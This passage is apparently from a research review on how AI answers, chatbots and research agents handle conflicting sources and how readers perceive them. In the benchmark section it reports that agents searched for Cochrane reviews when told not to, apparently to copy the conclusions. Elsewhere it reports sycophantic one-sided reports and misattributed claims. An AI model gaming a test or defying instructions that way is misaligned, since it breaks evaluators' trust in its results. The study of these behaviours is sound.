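Models are much worse at telling good news sites from bad ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports about 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5. The researchers asked a model for a number, told it that a named news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as rated by experts.

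Models showed little sign of trusting reliable sites more. The correlation between how much they changed their answers and the reliability of the site that supplied the figure was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards correct figures and resisting wrong ones, but not at distinguishing between sites. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when shown a wrong figure, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its correlation with reliability was also 0.03.

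Part of this result may arise because a model that can already answer correctly should reject a wrong figure from any source. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models fail to apply their own assessments of sources when they answer. When the researchers told models to rate a site's reliability before answering again, the ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (0.41), but the correlation between the experts' ratings and the change in the answer rose only to 0.09.

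The two studies are compatible. Schuster and colleagues used source names such as "Civil Registry", which signal an official source, and invented facts that the models had no prior knowledge of. Ashkinaze and colleagues used real news sites, whose names often reveal little about their quality, and asked about real facts.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 US users of AI chatbots. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and said they would trust a model less if it did not. The survey did not test whether they would notice when a model failed to do this.

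The date and position of a source also matter. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The models had to make a forecast from a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed in opposite directions. In some cases the more recent source was right. In others both sources covered the same period, and the right one was the one without signs of damage, such as gaps in the numbers or a note that the data were corrupted. The models favored the more recent source more consistently than they favored the undamaged one.

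They also tended to give more weight to whichever source came last in the prompt. Order can also affect larger models. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the category it gave for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they ran the same test twice. Removing publication dates made no measurable difference to its accuracy. Khatri and colleagues suggest that models recognise old pages from wording such as "as of" or "former". If so, an old page that still says "currently" could mislead them.

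### False stories with real web pages behind them

For misinformation, the suitable response is to reject one side, but CONFLICTS has too few cases to show how often models do so. Cattan and colleagues think they found only five cases because search engines push unreliable pages out of the top results. To get more, Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one search result for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets of results as misinformation, and 3.1% of the unaltered ones. It found no conflict in 28.1% of the altered sets.

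State propaganda is a harder test, because governments can place the same story on many sites. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They asked two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots challenged the premise.

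NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The AI summaries on search pages debunked the stories less often than the chatbots, but still in a majority of cases. Google's AI Overviews succeeded most of the time, while Bing's summaries usually failed.

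NPR also compared how often each tool left a false story completely unchallenged. For ordinary search results, that meant a first page whose only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The chatbots' merged answers left false stories unchallenged less often than the search results did, and the AI summaries did so more often. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

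AI answers depend on the sources available in the user's language. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR.

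Some answers included the correction where readers could miss it. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that it could not find official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. This answer would pass a check that looked only for a caveat. NPR did not count it as a debunk, but its test involved no readers, so it cannot show how many would have read that far.

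### When to settle a conflict and when to report it

A system can settle a conflict when it can explain why one source is wrong or how both can be right. For example, one source may use a later count, a mistaken date or a different definition. For the question "Who has the biggest airport?", Cattan and colleagues reject an answer that names only King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, the largest by area, but accept one that also names Atlanta's airport, the busiest by passengers. Both sources are right under different definitions of "biggest", so the answer doesn't need to present them as a debate.

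If people who had read the same evidence would still disagree, as they might about fasting and diabetes, the answer should report the disagreement. It should also make clear how much evidence each side has, to avoid false balance. Counting the pages that support each side is a poor way to measure that. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the researchers pointed out that its sources conflicted, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing gum was illegal.

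Systems will sometimes misjudge whether a dispute between sources is settled or still open. Reporting a settled dispute creates needless doubt, but readers can look into it, whereas they have little reason to investigate when an answer hides an open dispute.

Attributing claims to their sources reduces both risks. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the circulating numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This answer gave readers the source of the numbers and a reason to doubt them, without presenting them as one of two equal sides.

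## AI research reports on debated questions

Research agents write much longer answers than AI Overviews, so they have room to set out both sides of a debate. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked whether five agents do so: the deep-research modes of ChatGPT (running GPT-5), You.com, Perplexity and Google's Gemini, and the "Think Deeper" mode of Microsoft's Copilot. The results date from August 2025.

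The audit used 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents several perspectives on contentious issues. The questions favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers also asked 135 specialist questions but scored balance only on the debate questions.

### How the audit scored balance and confidence

Venkit and colleagues used a language model to score each answer in four steps:

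1. It split the answer into sentences, which the paper calls statements, and marked those that were filler.
2. It sorted the statements into those that agreed with the side the question favoured, those that disagreed and those that were neutral.
3. The answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.
4. The model rated how confident the wording was, from 1 to 5. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5.

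The test is lenient because a single opposing sentence is enough for a long report to count as balanced. But the test also counts a report as one-sided if every statement is neutral, which seems wrong.

The confidence ratings correlated fairly well (0.72) with two people's ratings of 100 answers. The paper reports no such check of the agree and disagree labels, on which its main result depends.

The researchers based the audit's measures on users' complaints from an earlier study, but no readers took part in the audit, so it did not measure perceived coherence, conflict awareness or readers' confidence. Its confidence score measures how confident the text sounds.

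### One-sided reports in cautious language

The five agents gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the debate questions and overconfident answers to between 0% and 19.6%. The table also includes GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

| System | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) | Share of one-sided answers that were overconfident (%) | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 28 | 142 |
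| You.com | 63.1 | 19.6 | 31 | 53 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 9 | 30 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 14 | 24 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0 | 37 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 24 | 35 |

Copilot was the most one-sided agent but was never overconfident. One-sidedness and overconfidence are therefore separate failures, even though an answer has to be one-sided to count as overconfident. Counting hedges, as *Answer Bubbles* did, would not detect a one-sided report that uses "may" in every paragraph.

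Perplexity's research mode used much less confident language than its ordinary search, which was very confident in over 90% of its answers. The share of one-sided answers fell less, from over 83% in ordinary search to 63.1% in research mode. Listing more sources did not guarantee balance. You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer and Perplexity's listed 8, but their answers were one-sided equally often.

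GPT-5 Deep Research did best on balance, but its reports were also by far the longest, which gave it more chances to include an opposing sentence. The exact percentages also call for some caution, because most do not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 168, so some systems probably have results for fewer questions.

No one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 systems. Newer tests of research agents often measure other qualities. For example, one leaderboard in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) scores reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, but doesn't score balance separately.

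### When the question asks for only one side

Someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water may want a one-sided list, for example to prepare for a classroom debate. The same agents could leave out a side much less often if asked, "Should we ban bottled water?", but the audit can't show whether they would, because it scored only leading questions.

In one example, Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 Deep Research both versions of a leading question. When they asked "why should we ban bottled water?", it mostly gave the case for a ban. When they asked why we should not, its answer included the arguments that bottled water had the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink and that a ban would lead to job losses. It also cited a university where plastic-bottle waste rose 8.5% after a ban because students bought other drinks.

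The agent evidently could find material for both sides, so a lack of evidence on the web does not explain what each report left out. The report against a ban mentioned the aim of reducing plastic waste and called the environmental impact of bottled water "real", but only to play both points down. Whether such a report counts as one-sided depends on how the model labels a few sentences like these.

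The researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the system favours the view the user seems to hold. The term is too harsh when a user really wants one side's arguments. But many people ask leading questions without meaning to, and a sentence or two about the opposing case would help them without hindering users who want only one side.

Phrasing alone does not explain the results, because agents given the same kind of question differed so much. Models can also learn to resist a slanted question. *SWAY* (2026), which measures how a question's built-in assumptions shift a model's stance, reports that having Claude Sonnet reason before answering nearly eliminated this effect on debate questions. The model still changed its answers when the researchers gave it evidence for one side.

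### How early findings steer a search

Even a neutral question can lead to a lopsided report, because what an agent reads first affects what it looks for next. If the first page describes a benefit, the agent may search for more about that benefit, open similar pages and stop before it reaches studies with conflicting results. Every citation in its report can then be accurate even if the sources are an unrepresentative sample.

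In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent the same documents in different orders. They ran a publicly available agent on the open-weight model Qwen2.5 32B and replaced its web search with a fixed set of documents for each of 36 debatable claims. Each document had a score from −1 (opposing the claim) to +1 (supporting it). For each claim, they ran the agent three times with the search tool ranking supporting documents first and three times with it ranking opposing documents first, for a total of 216 runs.

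After the agent had chosen two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders, on a scale 2 points wide. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search the agent was using different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had chosen a different sequence of documents in 75.0%.

The documents the agent read also represented the whole set poorly. Their average differed from the full set's average by 0.57, and in 49% of runs the two averages fell into different categories (for, against or neutral). Much of this difference is due to chance, since the average of two documents drawn at random from an evenly divided set would be off by about 0.5. The gap between the two orders is better evidence of steering, because the paired runs used the same random draws.

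Xiao and colleagues then tried to estimate the full set's average from what the agent had read. Their method resembles the way pollsters give extra weight to groups that rarely answer surveys. It has three parts:

- Before the search, a separate model predicts the score of every document in the set.
- When the agent reads a document, the method compares the real score with the prediction. The difference counts for less if the agent was very likely to choose that document, and for more if it was unlikely to.
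- Because a few documents can produce wild estimates, the method moves the result part of the way back towards the original prediction.

Suppose ten documents are evenly divided, so their true average is 0, and the model predicts 0 for each. The ranking gives each supporting document a 16% chance of selection and each opposing one a 4% chance. The agent reads two supporting documents, which average 1. An even-handed choice would have given each document a 10% chance, so the method multiplies their scores by 10/16 and gets 0.625. Moving halfway to the prediction gives about 0.31, which is still wrong but much closer to the true average.

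In the test with the public agent, the correction reduced the average error by 60.1%, from 0.57 to 0.23, and the gap between the two orders by 87.2%, from 0.58 to 0.07. The 60.1% reduction overstates the method's benefit, because the advance predictions alone had an error of 0.24. On 200 medical questions with two other model set-ups, order mattered less, with a gap of 0.24 before the correction and 0.15 after it. The average error there fell by only 9.2%.

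In a further 4,800 runs on medical questions, the researchers compared the agent's choice of documents with random selection, and its decisions about when to stop with a fixed length of ten rounds. When they repeated a question, the effect of document choice was moderately consistent (about 0.68, where 1 is perfect consistency), but the effect of stopping decisions was much less so (about 0.10). There is therefore stronger evidence that agents skew their reading by choosing certain documents than by stopping too soon.

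The correction needs a complete list of the available documents and the probability that the agent would choose each one, and nobody has either for the open web. The full set's average also isn't necessarily the truth, because it gives weak documents as much weight as strong ones. The study scored the documents that agents read, so it can't show how far the finished reports reflected the skew. It involved no human readers, so it measured none of the three reader outcomes.

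Some developers are trying to build agents that track disagreement as they search. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that rates the quality of its sources and records where they conflict, but its developers acknowledge that it can't fully prevent bias from early search results.

### Comparing AI conclusions with expert reviews

Auditors can compare a merged answer with an expert review of all the relevant studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a Princeton-led benchmark built from Cochrane reviews, in which experts search for the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and state a conclusion. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026. For each question, an agent searches the web and writes a paragraph, which a language model compares with the Cochrane review.

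An agent could do well on the test by finding the Cochrane review and copying its conclusion. Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, reports that agents searched for the Cochrane reviews even when instructed not to. The researchers therefore also ran a "clean-room" version of the test, which blocks Cochrane pages and search results published after the review.

The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicts. Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the agent includes. If an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it also includes 4 of the 10 facts in the reviewers' conclusion, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.42.

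That is about as well as any system has done in the clean-room test. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The best system in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 on an earlier set of reviews. The conclusions in the Cochrane reviews themselves score 0.95.

A low score does not mean that most of an answer is false. In the clean room, the reviews supported 45.0% of o3-deep-research's facts, contradicted 6.3%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest, some of which may be true. But its answers averaged about 30 facts each, so even with this low rate of contradiction, 73.1% of answers contained at least one contradicted fact.

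#### How the benchmark treats conflicting findings

The instructions tell agents to identify contradictions between sources and say where the evidence is inconsistent, but the benchmark does not score this separately. An agent earns credit for reporting a disagreement between trials only if the Cochrane review also mentions it. If the reviewers resolved the disagreement and left it out of their summary, an agent can lose precision by reporting it but loses nothing by omitting it.

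The benchmark is better at testing whether agents preserve uncertainty, because Cochrane reviewers usually state in their conclusions how certain the evidence is. When Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs, they found that 18 had failures in combining the evidence and 6 had failures in finding or choosing it. Some agents claimed that a treatment works based on evidence that Cochrane reviewers had called "very uncertain", even after retrieving the review.

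In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had called the diet's effect on major cardiovascular outcomes inconclusive and rated the evidence low to very low in certainty. Agents also described well-supported findings as weak.

The researchers also tested three products that people already use, without blocking the Cochrane reviews. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56.3% of Google's AI Overviews, 59.0% of answers from its AI Mode and 50.8% of answers from OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported most health claims in AI Overviews, but a claim can match the page it cites and still contradict a review of all the trials.

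The labels behind these figures involve some judgement. Two doctors who checked a sample agreed only 69% of the time on whether a review supported a fact, contradicted it or did neither. The study did not test how people read the answers, so it measured none of the three reader outcomes.

### Auditing reports claim by claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a direct measure of how agents handle conflict. They want research agents to keep a map that links each claim to the passages behind it and marks which sources support or contradict it. Auditors could then measure four things:

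- the share of claims that they can trace back to a source
- the share of citations that really support the claim
- the share of contradictions between sources that the agent reports
- the time an expert needs to check a claim

ConflictScore penalizes an answer for contested claims, whereas the third of these measures gives credit for reporting a conflict. In the invented example of supplement X, the 400-person trial conflicts with each of the three favourable trials, making three contradictions. The answer "X modestly lowers blood pressure" reports none of them and scores 0 out of 3. An answer that says the 400-person trial found no effect, contrary to the three smaller ones, scores 3 out of 3.

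Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an example but do not test it on real systems. Like ConflictScore, the proposal covers only the sources an agent retrieved, so auditors would also need to test the search, for instance by changing the order of the results and checking whether the conclusion changes.

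## The same conflicting claims read as one text or as several

An answer can include both sides of a dispute and still leave readers unaware that the sources disagree, because one continuous text looks like one consistent account. Psychologists studied this effect years before chatbots could merge web pages. They gave some readers conflicting claims in one text and others the same claims in several texts, then compared what each group noticed and remembered.

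### One author or several

In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2013), Stadtler, Scharrer, Brummernhenrich and Bromme gave university undergraduates partly conflicting information about a medical issue. Some students read it in a single document by one author, and others read it across four documents by different authors. The researchers also varied the authors' apparent expertise by presenting them as either medical doctors or high school students.

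The results concern students' awareness of conflicts, not perceived coherence or confidence. The researchers tested whether students remembered the conflicts and whether they acknowledged that the information was controversial when communicating what they had learned. Students who had read four documents did better on both measures, according to *How Do Readers Explain the Occurrence of Conflicts in Science Texts?* (Stadtler, Scharrer and Bromme, 2013), a companion study by three of the same researchers.

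Format affected how students reported the conflict when the authors were doctors, but made little difference when the authors were high school students. Stadtler and colleagues explain this by the effort it takes to notice that two passages contradict each other and to decide what to make of it. Students apparently thought that only the doctors' claims deserved that effort.

The single-document version had fewer authors as well as fewer texts, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. This matters for AI answers because they put everything in one text but can still name several sources.

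### How students explained the conflict

For the companion study, the researchers recruited 244 secondary school students at a German university's open day. The students read about 200 words on cholesterol in order to advise a fictitious friend with a high level of it. Each student read one of two conflicts:

- One passage stated that eating low-cholesterol products is an effective way to lower cholesterol, and another contradicted it.
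- One passage gave a single threshold for everyone, 200 milligrams per decilitre of blood, above which the risk of arteriosclerosis (hardening of the arteries) is high. Another claimed that the threshold varies from person to person.

Nothing in the texts pointed out the contradiction. Students saw the passages either on one website by one author or on two websites by different authors, and the authors were again presented as doctors or high school students.

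Students who noticed the conflict then rated 15 possible explanations for it on a six-point scale. Five were about the nature of knowledge, such as "There are no clear answers to many medical questions", and five were about faults in the source, such as "The author made a mistake". The other five were about the student's own lack of understanding, and students in every group rated these low. The table gives the average ratings for the first two kinds.

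| Format and author | Students | Nature of knowledge | Fault in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One website, high school student | 43 | 2.68 | 3.89 |
| One website, doctor | 50 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| Two websites, high school students | 48 | 3.01 | 3.81 |
| Two websites, doctors | 53 | 3.64 | 3.37 |

Students who read two websites were more inclined to attribute the conflict to the nature of knowledge. Their average rating was about 0.6 points higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 12.72, p < .001). Format accounted for about 6% of the variation in these ratings once the effects of the authors' expertise are set aside (partial eta squared = .063), a moderate effect for such a small change in presentation.

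Only the students who read two doctors' websites rated the nature of knowledge higher than a fault in the source as an explanation for the conflicting claims. Those who read one doctor's website rated both explanations fairly low. They hesitated to blame a doctor, but a single author's text also gave them less reason to think that medicine itself was unsettled. Readers of a merged AI answer could be in the same position if they regard the system as an expert.

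The format effect was larger for doctors (0.83 points) than for high school students (0.33), which resembles the pattern in *Dealing with Uncertainty*. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = .12).

The ratings also suggest a second reason why format made no difference in the earlier experiment when the authors were high school students. In the companion study, readers readily blamed such authors for the contradictions in both formats, and readers who attribute a contradiction to someone's mistake have no controversy to report.

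Only students who had noticed the conflict gave ratings, so the ratings measure how students interpreted it, not whether they noticed it. Forty-two students, about one in six, missed it, even though they had read a definition and an example of contradictory information and been told to write down any conflict they found, and the researchers had kept other material in the texts to a minimum. An AI system therefore can't rely on readers to spot a contradiction just because its answer contains both claims. Someone reading an answer on a phone has no such instructions and would probably miss more.

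Stadtler and colleagues don't report whether more students missed the conflict in one format than in the other. Their final sample had 93 students who read one website and 101 who read two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why a contradiction makes readers look at sources

The proposed explanation for the advantage of separate sources is that readers pay more attention to who said what when two sources contradict each other. *The Discrepancy-Induced Source Comprehension (D-ISC) Model* (Braasch and Bråten, 2017) describes two stages in this process.

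The first is automatic. Each new sentence reminds the reader of earlier material that resembles it, whether or not that material is true. If the two contradict each other, the reader has both in mind and can't fit them into one account.

The second stage takes deliberate effort. When the content doesn't resolve the contradiction, the reader turns to the sources and considers what they know and what motives they might have. The reader then understands the contradiction as a difference between two people's views and remembers each claim together with its source, as in a documents model.

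Braasch and colleagues were the first to test this idea, in an experiment with French undergraduates. Contradictions in short news reports led the students to return to the sources. In one report, an art critic said the public cheered a new show at the Paris opera, while a lighting technician said half the audience left before the interval. In the consistent version, the critic said the public booed. The students also named more sources when they summarised contradictory reports.

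However, the contradictory version also introduced the technician's claim with "On the contrary", while the consistent one used "In addition". Some of the effect may therefore have come from the phrase that signaled the disagreement.

Braasch and Bråten also describe a test in which Kammerer and Gerjets had German high school students read five separate web pages about L-carnitine, a supplement, and write a recommendation. When four pages claimed it improved athletic performance and one claimed it did not, students referred to more sources than when all five were favourable. A single dissenting page, which an AI system can easily leave out, was enough to change how they wrote.

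When sources agree, readers have less reason to keep track of them. In another experiment by Braasch and colleagues, American undergraduates read texts about whether social media is good or bad for society. Some texts repeated one another's arguments and others made their own. Students remembered the repeated arguments better but were worse at recognising who had made them, and they more often credited the wrong source. An AI answer that makes its sources appear to agree may likewise leave readers with a clear memory of the claims but little idea of where they came from.

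According to Braasch and Bråten, when a text contains a contradiction but names no sources, readers may invent a causal link between the two claims, or distort or soften one until it fits the other. The AI answer that gave *Prison Break* both a premiere date and a separate release date made its sources' conflicting claims seem compatible in much the same way. Readers may do this themselves when a merged answer reports conflicting claims without saying who made them.

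### How far the evidence for this mechanism goes

The evidence is strongest for two named sources that disagree within one short text. By 2022, Schoor and colleagues had found only three experiments that tested the mechanism by varying whether separate texts agreed or conflicted. Two of these used a single topic each. The third, by List and colleagues, covered four topics and found that whether the texts agreed or conflicted had no effect on students' use of sources, though students had particular trouble joining conflicting main ideas with words such as "however".

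This limitation matters less for AI answers than for ordinary web browsing, since an AI answer is also one text. If readers respond to a contradiction between named sources within a paragraph, a system could preserve much of the benefit of separate documents by writing "the art critic said" and "the lighting technician said". None of these experiments compared such a paragraph with separate pages, so separate pages may still work better.

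Readers respond differently to contradictions. Barzilai and Eshet-Alkalai had Israeli university students read four blog posts about desalinating seawater, either all in favour or two in favour and two against. Conflict improved understanding of the authors' viewpoints only among students who tended to see knowledge as uncertain, or as a matter of weighing arguments and evidence. Readers who expect every question to have one certain answer may therefore gain little from seeing who disagrees.

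Readers also need useful information about the sources. In *Readers' Processing and Use of Source Information*, Gottschling, Kammerer and Gerjets tracked the eye movements of 76 people reading conflicting scientific claims. Participants looked longer at details about the sources when the sources differed in trustworthiness. A row of small website icons beside an AI answer gives readers much less information for judging the sources than a description such as "a trial paid for by the manufacturer".

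Some of this research relies on eye-tracking, which has weaknesses. In *Using eye-tracking to assess sourcing during multiple document reading*, Salmerón, Gil and Bråten (2018) point out that a logo can attract the eye simply because it is conspicuous. They cite an experiment in which people asked to judge the trustworthiness of web pages spent no longer looking at the pages' logos than people who were not asked to. They conclude that asking readers whether they paid attention to sources may work better.

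Their criticism applies mainly to studies that record where people look throughout a reading session. It matters less for experiments that compare a contradictory text with a nearly identical consistent one, because a conspicuous logo would attract the eye equally in both. The experiment with news reports also found effects on students' summaries and memory, which were measured without eye-tracking.

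### When separate sources help and when a textbook is better

Separate sources do not always improve understanding. Wiley and Voss (1999), in *Constructing Arguments from Multiple Sources*, had students learn about the Irish Potato Famine. Some read several documents on a website that could show two side by side, while others read the same information as a textbook chapter. The researchers then asked for different kinds of writing, including an argument and a narrative, about what caused the large changes in Ireland's population.

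The students who understood the subject best were those who read the separate sources and wrote an argument. Their essays connected causes and combined information from different places more than the other students' essays did, and they also did better on two tests:

- In the inference test, students judged statements that they could reach only by combining sources, such as "As rent costs increased, emigration from Ireland increased."
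- In the analogy test, they rated how similar the causes of other events were to those of Ireland's population decline. One of the events was the introduction of a poll tax in the American South after the Civil War. It involved no mass death, but, like the decline in Ireland, it was related to political inequality and struggles between classes.

*Supporting Understanding Through Task and Browser Design* (Wiley, 2001) found that students learned less from the website than from the textbook when their task did not require combining sources. Writing an argument leads students to compare the documents because they have to find support for a thesis. A narrative requires less comparison because they can take events from each document in turn, and a textbook author has already put those events in order.

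Wiley then tested whether the side-by-side windows had mattered. In a failed pilot, students began by dragging the second window off the screen. After Wiley changed the software to prevent this, many still left a graph in one window and read everything in the other. In the experiment, 30 undergraduates read about the famine with one window, with two, or with two plus instructions explaining what the windows were for. Students who wrote arguments did better on all three measures than those who wrote narratives. Among students with two windows, however, only those who wrote arguments and had the instructions did clearly better on all three measures than students who wrote narratives with one window.

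These comparisons are fragile because each condition had only about five students. In a second experiment, 40 undergraduates read about earthquakes and volcanoes and explained the eruption of Mount St. Helens. Students who wrote arguments again did better on all three measures. The number of windows clearly affected only one measure, the share of sentences that combined information instead of copying it.

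Eye-tracking of four students suggests how the task made a difference. All four first read the documents one at a time. The two who were going to write narratives stopped there, but the two who were going to write arguments went back and compared documents, rereading sentences that explained the causes of the famine.

These experiments measured understanding and the integration of information, not any of the three reader outcomes. They varied how sources were presented but did not focus on contradictions. Still, they are a reason not to assume that five open pages are always better than one answer. A person who wants a quick overview and has no reason to compare the pages may learn more from a well-organised merged text. Schoor and colleagues also note that asking readers for an argument may help only those who already know enough about the subject.

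### From students' texts to AI answers

In the experiments by Stadtler and colleagues, the single document contained the same contradiction as the separate ones, so a careful reader could find it. The experiments therefore show the effect of format alone. Many AI answers do not include both claims, and such omissions would add to that effect.

The single documents on cholesterol presented incompatible claims without comment. A good AI answer can say that doctors disagree and name who holds each view, which should make the conflict much harder to miss.

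Merging can also make some conflicts easier to see. Braasch and Bråten give the example of one text that recommends cutting CO2 emissions and another that tells readers not to worry about greenhouse gases. A reader who doesn't know that CO2 is a greenhouse gas may not realise that the texts disagree. A merged answer that used the same term for both claims and put them in adjacent sentences would remove that obstacle. This possible benefit follows from the theory, but none of these experiments tested it.

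It is less clear how readers would explain a contradiction in AI-written text. The students in Germany judged human authors, and whom they blamed depended strongly on whether an author was a doctor or a high school student. An AI system fits neither role. Readers who see it as an expert may hesitate to blame it, as the students did with the single doctor. Others may assume it made something up and dismiss a real scientific dispute as an AI error.

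The participants were also young students completing a task in a research session. In the companion study, the average age was under 18 and 85% of participants were female. Older people looking up their own symptoms have more at stake and might read more carefully, but they might also want one clear answer.

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. In June 2026, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari presented a study of multiple-documents literacy, the ability to evaluate information by judging its content and sources and checking one source against another. *Using AI and Other Sources for Information Verification* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the study surveyed about 800 people in Israel. Participants made a decision about a health question, saw real screenshots of answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and then decided again. The answers varied in whether they drew on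 reliable or unreliable sources.

The AI answers made no significant difference for people who already agreed with the experts. Among the others, seeing AI answers that conflicted with each other more than doubled the ability to make an informed decision. Bruns suggests that uncertainty may have prompted people to think harder, and that asking a chatbot for conflicting responses could therefore be a useful strategy.

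The size of this benefit is hard to judge because Bruns does not give the rates, and a rate that more than doubles could have risen from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85%. The reported outcome is the quality of people's decisions, which is not one of the three reader outcomes and does not establish that people noticed the conflict. The disagreement was also between separate AI answers. An explicit disagreement within one merged answer might prompt the same reflection, but only if readers noticed it.

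## The same facts read as a summary or as links

Even when an AI answer leaves nothing out, it can affect what a reader learns, because the system has already found the sources and combined them. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, studied this effect in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people used either an AI-written answer or ordinary web links to learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden or coping with financial scams, and then wrote advice for a friend.

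Melumad, a professor of marketing, explains the theory in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025). People who search the web have to open links, read pages and combine what they find, and this "friction" gives them a deeper and more original understanding. The theory applies even when every source agrees, so it differs from the idea that contradictions make readers pay attention to who is speaking.

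### An experiment with identical facts

For the first experiment, Melumad and Yun recruited 1,104 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. This is close to what people do at home, but differences between the groups could come from the amount of information they read rather than its format. Several gardening pages may contain more information than one ChatGPT reply, which would give the people who read them more to write about.

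The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed that difference. Participants had the same gardening task but could type only one query, which did not run a real search. Everyone received the same results, shown to one group as a series of linked websites and to the other as a ChatGPT-style summary.

The people who read the summary still reported shallower knowledge. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports that across the experiments, summary readers consistently spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They then put less thought and time into their advice, felt less ownership of it, and wrote shorter advice that was more like other participants'. Their advice also contained fewer references to facts, according to a press release that Price (2025) reproduces in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*.

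Because both groups had the same facts available, missing information in the summary can't explain the result. But the groups may not have read the same things, since people with links chose which pages to open and in what order, while people with the summary all had the same text. That probably explains some of the similarity in the summary group's advice.

The summary readers also spent less time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a summary would work as well as links for someone who studied it for just as long. In Melumad and Yun's theory, the shorter time is part of the problem, though a busy gardener might see it as the main advantage of a summary.

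Hedrih gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The experiment was so large that, if the two groups were about equal in size, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) would be statistically significant. A gap that small would be hard to see in any one person's advice. The results are good evidence that format has some effect, but they don't show that the effect is large enough to outweigh the time saved.

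People who read the summary reported learning less than people who read the links. This is mildly reassuring, because a common worry about AI answers is that fluent writing makes people think they understand a subject better than they do. It does not rule out overconfidence, since someone can feel poorly informed about gardening in general and still be certain of the one planting date they read.

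None of the accounts of the seven experiments, including the abstract and Melumad's own article, mentions conflicting sources, perceived coherence, confidence in a conclusion, or a measure of conflict awareness. Applying the findings to disagreement therefore requires an inference. People who spend less time with individual sources have fewer chances to notice that two of them conflict, but a summary that states the conflict could make up for this.

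### Summaries with live links

In the third experiment, all participants used Google to learn about leading a healthier lifestyle, reading either ordinary search results or an AI Overview. The pattern was the same, so the earlier results are unlikely to have come from something peculiar to ChatGPT, such as its chat format or people's opinions of it.

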